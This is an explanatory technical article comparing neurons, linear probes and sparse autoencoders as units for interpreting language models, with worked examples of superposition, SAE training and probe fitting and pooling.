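# Sparse autoencoders, linear probes or raw activations: which unit to use for interpreting neural networks

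## Neurons, directions, probes and sparse autoencoders explained

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers in a language model, called weights, until the model predicts text well, but they don't write the rules it follows. Researchers can inspect every calculation in the trained model, but almost none of the calculations are labeled with what they mean.

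Researchers therefore have to decide what they are explaining before they can explain it. One might say that a neuron detects French. Another might say that a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions does, or might train a second network to produce a list of candidates and find one for French. These claims are about different objects, so evidence for one may not support the others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, describes the problem as how best to carve a network "at its joints" and distinguishes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a human concept and look for a part that matches. The unit of analysis is the part that gets named in either approach.

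Neurons were the first unit researchers used to interpret networks, but they later became unpopular. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) observes that most current tools build on learned features, directions, or separate models that describe a network's internal state in words.

### From tokens to neurons

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector and usually written h. A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space, which is why so much of the field's vocabulary is geometric.

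The activation vector that comes up most often is the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here r₀ is the token's starting vector. The term a is the output of the layer's attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and m is the output of its MLP (feed-forward) block, which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the network turns the sum into a score for every possible next token.

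The neurons sit inside the MLP block. In recent models such as Llama they are gated, which makes them a little more complicated than the textbook neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the arithmetic. Let x be the residual-stream vector after a rescaling step. A neuron has two weight vectors on its input side, the gate and the up-projection, and it computes

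g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

activation = Swish(g) × u

The dot denotes the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is large when two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways. Swish is a fixed function, g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then multiplies its activation, a single number, by a third fixed vector called its output vector and adds the product to the residual stream.

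For example, if g = 4, Swish gives about 3.9. With u = 2, the activation is about 7.9, so the neuron adds 7.9 times its output vector. With u = −2, it subtracts the same amount. If g = −4, Swish gives about −0.07, and the neuron does almost nothing unless u is very large. So the gate mostly determines whether the neuron has an effect, and the sign of the up-projection determines whether it adds or subtracts its output vector.

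A gated neuron can thus act strongly when its activation is negative as well as when it is positive, with opposite effects. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, counts the two signs separately, as neuron poles. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" only when its activation is negative, by adding its output vector in reverse. It does this both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary because, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, flipping the signs of both the up-projection and the output vector does not change the neuron's behaviour. In a Qwen model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the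 3rd.

Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, has 442,368 neurons, with 12,288 in each of its 36 layers. The MLP's output m is the sum of what all the neurons in the layer contribute, and it has the width of the residual stream. An entry of m is therefore not a neuron, although earlier comparisons used those entries as their "neuron" baseline, as Arora and colleagues complain.

### Why the axes matter in one place and not in another

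A vector's coordinates depend on the choice of axes, and a network's own axes may not mean anything. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors with which tokens start. If we apply an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation, to the embedding and apply its inverse in the weights that come next, the network computes the same outputs even though the coordinates have changed. Nothing in the architecture favours the old coordinates, so we have no reason to expect the 517th entry, for example, to mean anything in particular. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a non-privileged basis. The residual stream also has a non-privileged basis.

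The rotation trick fails inside the MLP because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. ReLU is a simpler example than Swish. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns two neurons with values (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the network computes. The neurons' axes are called a privileged basis because the architecture itself singles them out.

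A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron has a meaning, and may encourage training to align meanings with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will align. The residual stream has no preferred axes by design, but it can pick up some traces of them from training. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reported in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some of its coordinates stand out in trained models. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes rotating the parameters, training the model, and then undoing the rotation. Plain gradient descent ends at the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam does not.

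### Directions and superposition

Where the axes are arbitrary, the natural unit is a direction, meaning any vector in activation space, whether or not it runs along an axis. To read a direction, take its dot product with the activation vector. Researchers say that a network represents a concept linearly if moving along one direction tracks that concept. When several features are present (a feature being a property that the network itself is supposed to represent), the activation vector is then a weighted sum:

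h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Each W is a feature's direction, and each x measures how strongly that feature is present. Only this last step has to be linear. The features themselves can be highly nonlinear functions of a passage's letters, such as whether it is in French or sarcastic.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that this definition had combined two separate ideas. The first, which Olah wanted to keep, is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. The second is that every feature occupies a single dimension. This need not be true, since a network might represent the days of the week as a loop. A single property, such as "it is Tuesday", would still correspond to a direction. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish the weak claim that networks represent some concepts linearly from the strong claim that they represent all concepts linearly. The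 success of many practical tools supports the weak claim, while studies of particular models have found exceptions to the strong one.

Directions matter for neurons too, because many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. As Tigges and colleagues note, whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one considers a single concept, and responses that look unrelated may serve one computation.

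Polysemanticity can have more than one cause. Suppose a layer of two neurons holds two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but a 45-degree rotation gives each feature its own axis. Another possible cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so no rotation can separate them all.

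The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −0.5. We read each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation vector.

| Features active, each at strength 1 | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

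When only A is active, the overlap produces false readings for B and C, but they are negative, so a ReLU removes them. In this case, two dimensions represent three features without error. When A and B are both active, the ReLU still correctly sets C to zero, but it can't correct the readings for A and B, which are half their true values. When all three are active, the directions cancel and the vector is zero.

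Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active at the same time. If each of the three is active one per cent of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active together in about one in a hundred of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, the figure is four in seven. The theory therefore depends heavily on sparsity, the assumption that any given feature is usually absent. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training small networks on artificial data. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when features were common, but represented more of them when features were rare.

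The same plane shows how superposition would look to someone studying neurons. If the two axes are neurons and A lies along the horizontal one, the horizontal neuron takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for A, B and C, so it responds to all three. The vertical neuron takes the values 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so it is positive for B and negative for C. Researchers disagree about how closely real language models resemble this picture. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects such compression only in the residual stream.

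### Finding a direction with labels, or without them

A linear probe is the simplest way to find a direction for a concept one already has in mind. Collect texts in which the concept is present and texts in which it is absent, run the network on all of them, and save the activation vectors. Then fit a weight vector w and a number b so that the score

w · h + b

comes out positive for the first group and negative for the second. The network itself does not change. Fitting the probe is cheap; the expense lies in the labels, which Sharkey and colleagues say can take substantial human effort even for a single concept. They also stress that a probe detects a correlation. It can succeed on information that happens to be present in the activations and that the network never uses.

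The best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction along which the network represents it, which matters when a probe is used for more than detection. Suppose feature A lies along (1, 0) and feature B lies 60 degrees away, along (0.5, 0.87). A probe for A that is unaffected by B must be at right angles to B, which gives w = (1, −0.58), tilted 30 degrees away from A. This probe detects A perfectly, but adding w to the activations would raise A by 1.33 and also lower B by 0.67.

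A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, dispenses with labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the first network's activation vectors from a small number of ingredients. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the general form. An encoder turns the activation vector into a longer list, and a decoder turns the list back:

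z = f(h)

reconstruction = b + Dz

The encoder f is traditionally one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of the dictionary D is that latent's direction. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in h, which is what allows an SAE to pull apart features in superposition; older methods such as principal component analysis can never return more directions than there are dimensions. Training minimises the average of

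‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λΩ(z)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation vector the SAE fails to reconstruct. Ω is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct everything by activating many latents at once.

In the earlier example of three features in a plane, an SAE can make errors even if its encoder and dictionary both use the three correct directions. With only A active, it sets z to (1, 0, 0) and reconstructs the vector exactly. With A and B active, it sets z to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. A slower method that searched afresh for each input would find the right answer, (1, 1, 0), which has the fewest active entries of all the non-negative combinations that produce this vector. Lamsiyah and colleagues count this gap between a quick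 encoder and a proper search among the reasons an SAE can miss structure. The penalty also distorts the latents slightly. If Ω is the sum of the latents' sizes and λ is 0.2, the loss for a lone feature of strength 1 is lowest when its latent is 0.9. Several SAE variants exist largely to avoid this shrinkage.

More importantly, the formula rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity but has no term for the computation that the network goes on to perform. A latent is therefore a guess at a feature, and careful authors distinguish between the two terms.

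### Two meanings of "raw activations"

Both methods can be compared with using the network's raw activations, a term that has two meanings in the literature. It can mean the whole activation vector, passed as a block to a probe or some other tool, or the activations of individual neurons, each interpreted separately.

"Raw activations" can mean the whole activation vector or its individual coordinates, the neurons. If every activation vector is rotated and the probe's weights are rotated to match, every score w · h + b stays the same. A probe's success on the whole vector is therefore no evidence that individual coordinates mean anything, while a result about single neurons depends entirely on the coordinates. Lamsiyah and colleagues mean the whole vector when they ask researchers to compare SAE-based classifiers with probes on the original activations, whereas Arora and colleagues use neurons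 as the units when they trace a behaviour through a small set of MLP activations. A claim that raw activations beat SAEs could rest on either kind of experiment, but only the neuron-by-neuron kind would be an argument for neurons.

These options can be combined. A probe computes a weighted sum of numbers, which can be the entries of the residual stream, the activations of a layer's neurons, or the latents of an SAE. With latents, the score is w · z + b. Since the SAE computes z from h, the latents cannot contain any information about the text that h lacks, and they lose whatever falls into the reconstruction error. But they may arrange the information more conveniently, so that a probe can use a handful of readable entries instead of several thousand opaque ones. Neurons can also be used as directions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses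 the output vectors of single neurons to change a model's behaviour, which requires no labels and no dictionary training.

### What a unit is for

Much of the disagreement arises because people want units for different jobs. Lamsiyah and colleagues use the example of sentiment. A feature may predict sentiment, be useful for steering it, or be what the model itself uses to judge it, and each of these claims needs its own test.

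*Detecting* means telling whether a known concept is present, for instance whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. A detector only has to be accurate on new examples, so it can use a signal that merely correlates with the concept, as long as the correlation holds.

*Changing* a model's behaviour, often called steering, means adding to its activations or editing them. In an extreme case, the website *Neuron Persona Library* took each neuron in Qwen3-8B, added or subtracted a large multiple of its output vector, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model said that it was someone or something other than an AI; steering with one neuron produced "I am a smallpox virus." The added or subtracted vectors were up to 1.25 times the typical length of the residual-stream vector, so the experiment shows that steering with these neurons can change what the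 model says, but gives little evidence of what they do in ordinary use.

*Explaining* a network's answer means identifying the variables it uses to compute it. The usual evidence is ablation, which means switching a unit off to see what changes. Arora and colleagues also do the reverse, setting every unit outside a proposed mechanism to its average value and checking that the behaviour survives. Even a clear result can mislead, because when a network has two routes to the same answer, disabling one may not change the output.

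*Discovering* means finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Probes are poorly suited to this because someone has to name the concept before collecting the labels. An SAE or a catalogue of neurons produces candidates without anyone naming a concept first, though a person or another model still has to work out what each candidate means.

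## The case for sparse autoencoders

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known version of the argument for sparse autoencoders. It starts with a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If such neurons are common, a list of neurons and their meanings won't explain the model, and researchers need to list something other than neurons.

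The case for sparse autoencoders assumes that a network represents concepts as directions, which it adds together. It also assumes that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the directions overlap, and that only a few concepts are present on any one token. If so, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and a method that searches for such sums across billions of vectors should find the list without anyone naming the concepts first.

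All three premises are assumptions about the network, which Bricken and colleagues supported with toy models and examples from earlier research. The conclusion also needs an assumption about the method, namely that the dictionary with the best trade-off between sparsity and accuracy is the one the network uses. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that older dictionary-learning algorithms often recover the same dictionary on every run, in theory and in practice, but can't handle the millions or billions of tokens that language models require. SAEs can handle that much data, but they aren't guaranteed to recover the same dictionary each time.

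Bricken and colleagues' second reason for preferring the weaker method was that a very powerful search might find features that the network itself cannot access. Finding the exact sparsest code for a vector is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and the network certainly isn't solving it. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at reading overlapping features. This is only a plausibility argument, but it suggests that using a quick encoder is partly an advantage.

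They also tried to train networks whose neurons each represented one feature from the start, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, because training for prediction can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron responds only to context A, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

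Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

### One activation vector, coded twice

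Imagine a layer with four neurons that represents six concepts, each by raising a different pair of neurons equally. Korean text raises neurons 1 and 2, for example, and HTTP requests raise neurons 1 and 3. On a web request that contains Korean, with Korean at strength 3 and HTTP at strength 1, the activation vector is

h = 3 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 1 × (1, 0, 1, 0) = (4, 3, 1, 0)

Three of the four neurons are active in this vector. The most active, neuron 1, could indicate Korean, HTTP requests or citations. A dictionary with a latent for each of the six pairs represents the same vector with two active latents, each with one meaning. An encoder can find these two in one step. For each latent in the dictionary, it adds the activations of that latent's two neurons, subtracts those of the other two, halves the result and applies a ReLU.

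| Latent (its neurons) | Before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text (1, 2) | (4 + 3 − 1 − 0) / 2 = 3 | 3 |
| HTTP requests (1, 3) | (4 + 1 − 3 − 0) / 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Citations (1, 4) | (4 + 0 − 3 − 1) / 2 = 0 | 0 |
| Dialogue (2, 3) | (3 + 1 − 4 − 0) / 2 = 0 | 0 |
| DNA sequences (2, 4) | (3 + 0 − 4 − 1) / 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Arabic script (3, 4) | (1 + 0 − 4 − 3) / 2 = −3 | 0 |

The reconstruction is exact, as it would be for any two concepts that share a neuron. But if Korean and Arabic are both present at strength 1, the vector is (1, 1, 1, 1) and every latent is zero. Even a better encoder couldn't determine which concepts are present, because HTTP requests with DNA, or citations with dialogue, would produce the same vector. These collisions are much rarer when there are thousands of dimensions and few active concepts.

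### From activations to labelled latents

In practice, the dictionary is unknown, so training has to learn it along with the encoder. Bricken and colleagues did this for a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They ran the model on 40 million passages, saved the neuron activations for 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on about 8 billion of these activation vectors, periodically restarting latents that had stopped activating. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron.

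Many polysemantic units appear to represent a single concept in the texts that activate them most, but respond to a mixture of things at lower activations. To interpret latents, Bricken and colleagues therefore drew examples from the whole range of activations. One latent seemed to track Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. Of the tokens on which the latent was active, 81 per cent were Arabic. The share rose from 25 per cent where the latent was barely active to 98 per cent where it was strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part of the total.

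Labeling thousands of latents by hand is too slow, so researchers use language models to do it. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude examples of a latent's activity and asked for an explanation. They then had Claude predict the latent's activity on 540 new tokens from the explanation alone, and scored the explanation by the rank correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Scores like this can miss labels that are too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a latent in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every "stop" still scored highly. They warn that the problem gets worse as latents become more specific. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore want labels tested on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble examples of the concept but don't contain it.

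The last step is to intervene. An SAE's training never uses the network's output, so if changing a latent has the effect its label predicts, this is evidence that the latent reflects something about the network as well as the data. Ablating the Arabic latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. Researchers can also pin a latent at a high value and see what the model writes. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the form of edit that keeps reconstruction error out of the result:

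h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited list of latents. Feeding the network b + Dz′ instead would also discard whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect would reflect both the edit and the missing information.

One of the paper's authors rated 412 samples from 162 units without knowing which units were latents and which were neurons. The 14-point scale covered confidence in an interpretation, its fit with the unit's activity and effects, and its specificity. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The gap was smaller in an automated test, in which Claude was given a unit's label and judged whether the unit made particular tokens more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

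These results are good evidence for the dictionary in that model but weaker evidence for dictionaries in modern models, because the human ratings came from one co-author and the model had only 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues also ran two controls. They trained a second transformer from a different random start and found an Arabic latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the Arabic latent in the first. In a model with shuffled weights, they found mainly single-token latents and others they couldn't interpret, although later studies of random networks have complicated that comparison.

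### Scaling to production models

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

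One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, even though the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model identified itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to errors in code, including division by zero, invalid inputs, and a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

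Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the SAE's latents merely duplicated individual neurons. For 82 per cent of the latents they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3. In an automated comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, the latents were significantly more interpretable on average.

But the dictionaries were far from complete, and 65 per cent of the latents in the largest one were dead, meaning they did not activate once in 10 million tokens. The researchers also acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to tell whether their latents faithfully captured the model's computations.

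Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7 per cent in an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents. They started each latent with matching input and output directions, and added a training term that made dead latents help to reconstruct the remaining error. They also showed that an SAE's apparent quality depends heavily on the measure used. When they replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. On a more common measure, the same SAE scored 98.2 per cent. That measure compares the reconstruction with setting the residual stream to zero, which harms the model's predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

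### What the newer designs repair

The original penalty, L1, is the sum of the latents' activations, so it shrinks them as well as limiting how many are active. Scaling the activations back up isn't always enough, because the penalty may also have distorted the latents' directions.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced the gated SAE, which uses one calculation to determine whether a latent is active and another to determine how strongly. It applies the sparsity penalty only to the first. In typical settings, it needed half as many active latents as a standard SAE for comparable reconstruction.

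Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, simplified this into the JumpReLU SAE. Suppose a latent's reading is 2 when its concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent. A ReLU lets both through. Subtracting 0.3 from every reading removes the false positive but also reduces 2 to 1.7. A JumpReLU sets readings below a learned threshold, say 0.5, to zero and leaves the others unchanged, giving 0 and 2. The training penalty can then be the number of active latents, called L0, however large their readings are. A tiny change in the threshold usually leaves this number unchanged, so ordinary training gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. The researchers estimate that signal from readings very close to the threshold.

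Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. This controls sparsity directly, but every token gets the same number of latents however much information its activation vector contains. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead apply the limit to a whole batch. With 4,096 tokens and k = 32, the SAE keeps the 131,072 largest activations wherever they occur. In their tests, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level tested but preserved the model's predictions better at only one of three, so more accurate reconstruction evidently doesn't always preserve more of what the network uses.

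All these designs still reward sparsity, which can produce the wrong concepts. Suppose the network represents the name "Lily" by adding a direction for female names to a direction for Lily. A faithful code would use two latents, but an SAE can use just one by giving its Lily latent the sum of both directions and leaving the female-names latent off. This is called absorption, and the top examples of the female-names latent wouldn't reveal that it fails to activate on "Lily". In feature splitting, the general latent disappears and only specific ones remain. An SAE may also merge independent concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", into a single latent. These problems tend to get worse as dictionaries grow.

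*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with nested dictionaries. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, the first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors. Because the early latents must also work without a specialised Lily latent later in the list, training favours keeping the general concept intact in them.

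The researchers measured absorption with latents for the first letters of words, using linear probes to establish the correct answers. With 40 active latents per token, the nested autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. Nesting had modest drawbacks, lowering the explained variance from 72 to 70 per cent and making training about 50 per cent longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting does not guarantee the same latents across training runs.

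### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation vector but not the calculation that produced it. Its latents typically combine a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing one back through an MLP layer quickly becomes unmanageable. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore give the second network a different task. A transcoder takes the MLP layer's input x and predicts the layer's output, with training that minimises

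‖MLP(x) − (b + Dz)‖² + λΩ(z), where z = f(x)

Each latent has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the result. This makes the transcoder a wider version of the layer, with few units active at once.

Sparse autoencoders make connections between layers easier to trace. Suppose a latent in one layer has activation z and output direction d, and a latent in a later layer has input direction e. Ignoring attention and rescaling, the first latent adds z(d · e) to the second's pre-activation. Only z depends on the text, since d · e is fixed by the weights. A researcher can therefore list the possible connections once, then see which of them matter for a particular sentence.

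Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. But a transcoder is a substitute for the original layer, and different calculations can produce nearly the same outputs, so matching its outputs closely doesn't prove that the transcoder works the same way as the layer.

### Open suites and the defence in 2025 and 2026

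Training SAEs for a whole model is expensive, which limited research outside companies. In response, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B models and some layers of the 27B model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also added transcoders, including cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers.

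In January 2026, Arora and colleagues described sparse dictionaries as a dominant approach but noted that methods trained with labels often outperform them. Defenders of sparse dictionaries have responded to such results in different ways.

The most optimistic answer is that the faults can be fixed. In their Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues argue that the problems of larger SAEs come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental, and that other problems may have similarly simple solutions. Their absorption results are strong evidence for the first claim, at least for the faults they measured, but the second depends on future research.

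Google DeepMind makes a more practical case. Its *Gemma Scope* page presents SAEs as "microscopes" for locating the source of problems such as hallucinations, and recommends transcoders for studying behaviour that takes several steps. Yet its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". Google DeepMind thinks the existing tools are worth using, but not necessarily that improving them is the best use of researchers' time.

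Lamsiyah and colleagues, who want SAEs tested against probes wherever the concept is already known, defend a narrower role for SAEs. Citing Peng and colleagues (2025), they argue that a reusable vocabulary of latents can still help researchers explore a model without a predefined target. This version of the case relies least on the original theory, because a latent can suggest a useful hypothesis even if the network has no matching unit, provided that researchers then test the hypothesis by other means.

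## The case for linear probes

Researchers who use linear probes usually know what they want to detect before they look inside the network, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack or whether a statement is true. Given labelled examples of each answer, they only need to find a direction that separates one answer from the other, which doesn't require a list of the network's features or a theory of superposition.

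A linear probe takes the whole activation vector as input, so it loses nothing to reconstruction error. With an SAE, nobody can say in advance whether a given concept lies in the part that the reconstruction misses. Researchers can also test a probe directly, by fitting it on some labelled examples and counting its mistakes on the others. They have no such labels for a whole SAE dictionary, so SAE developers have relied on indirect measures such as sparsity and reconstruction error.

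### Fitting the probe

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions. Two texts that contain the concept give the activation vectors (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two texts without it give (0, 0) and (1, 1). The simplest probe uses the difference of means. The positive examples average (2.5, 1.5) and the negative ones (0.5, 0.5), so

w = (2.5, 1.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (2, 1)

The point halfway between the two means is (1.5, 1). Its score is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4, which is the threshold.

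| Activation vector | Concept present? | Score | Above 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| (3, 2) | Yes | 8 | Yes |
| (0, 0) | No | 0 | No |
| (1, 1) | No | 3 | No |

The probe classifies all four correctly. If an SAE preserved only the second number, (2, 1) and (1, 1) would become identical, and no classifier could tell them apart.

The usual alternative is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability,

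p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With w = (2, 1) and b = −4, the first vector gets a probability of 0.73, and the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) is about 0.17. Doubling w and b changes none of the verdicts but cuts the loss to 0.06. Doubling them again cuts it further. As *Probing the Probes* (2025) points out, when a line separates the two groups perfectly the loss has no finite minimum, and the weights grow forever. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. An L2 penalty uses the sum of the squared weights. An L1 penalty uses the sum of their absolute values and tends to set many of them to exactly zero.

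The two methods can also disagree about the direction. Every example counts equally towards a difference of means, whereas logistic regression depends most on the examples near the boundary. Without a penalty, its direction in this example gradually turns towards (1, 0), which ignores the second number, because that leaves the widest gap between the closest members of the two groups. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the second number represents. If it tracks the length of the text, and the positive examples happen to be longer, the difference of means has picked up length along with the concept. If it is part of how the network represents the concept, logistic regression has discarded part of that representation.

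With real models, the main danger is overfitting. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 activation vectors of 4,096 numbers each can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random, so only its score on held-out examples is informative. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), which studies models that fine-tuning has made harmful, uses a typical method. It divides the examples into five parts, fits a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. It reports the average AUC, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

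Researchers often train a probe at every layer because it is hard to know beforehand where a concept will be easiest to read. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instead use one layer from the middle of the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that read all the layers at once, and their performance fell as the researchers removed layers. When researchers try many layers and keep the best, luck will inflate the result unless they choose the layer on one set of examples and report the score on another.

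Training a linear probe with an L2 penalty is also reproducible. The loss has a single minimum, so two researchers with the same data and settings will get the same probe. This isn't guaranteed for SAEs or more elaborate probes. Kramár and colleagues found that their nonlinear probes varied a good deal with the random starting point, so they trained many and used validation data to choose among them.

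### From many tokens to one score

A text may have a single label but has an activation vector for every token, so the researcher needs a rule for combining them, known as pooling. One option is to use only the last token's vector, which can contain information from all the earlier tokens. Others are to average the probe's scores across tokens or take the highest.

Suppose a probe with a threshold of zero scores the tokens of two 1,000-token prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Ten consecutive tokens in the middle of the harmful prompt score 8, as does one token in the harmless prompt, and all the others score −1.

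| Pooling rule | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 (missed) | −1 (correct) |
| Mean | −0.91 (missed) | −0.99 (correct) |
| Maximum | 8 (caught) | 8 (false alarm) |
| Highest mean of any 10 tokens in a row | 8 (caught) | −0.1 (correct) |

The rolling window does best here because the harmful passage in the example is exactly as long as the window. A moving average is a softer version of the same idea. If each new value is the mean of the current token's score and the previous value, a single score of 8 among zeros raises the average to only 4, while three in a row raise it to 7.

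An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has two learned vectors, q for a token's importance and v for its score, and computes

Σ exp(q · h) (v · h) / Σ exp(q · h)

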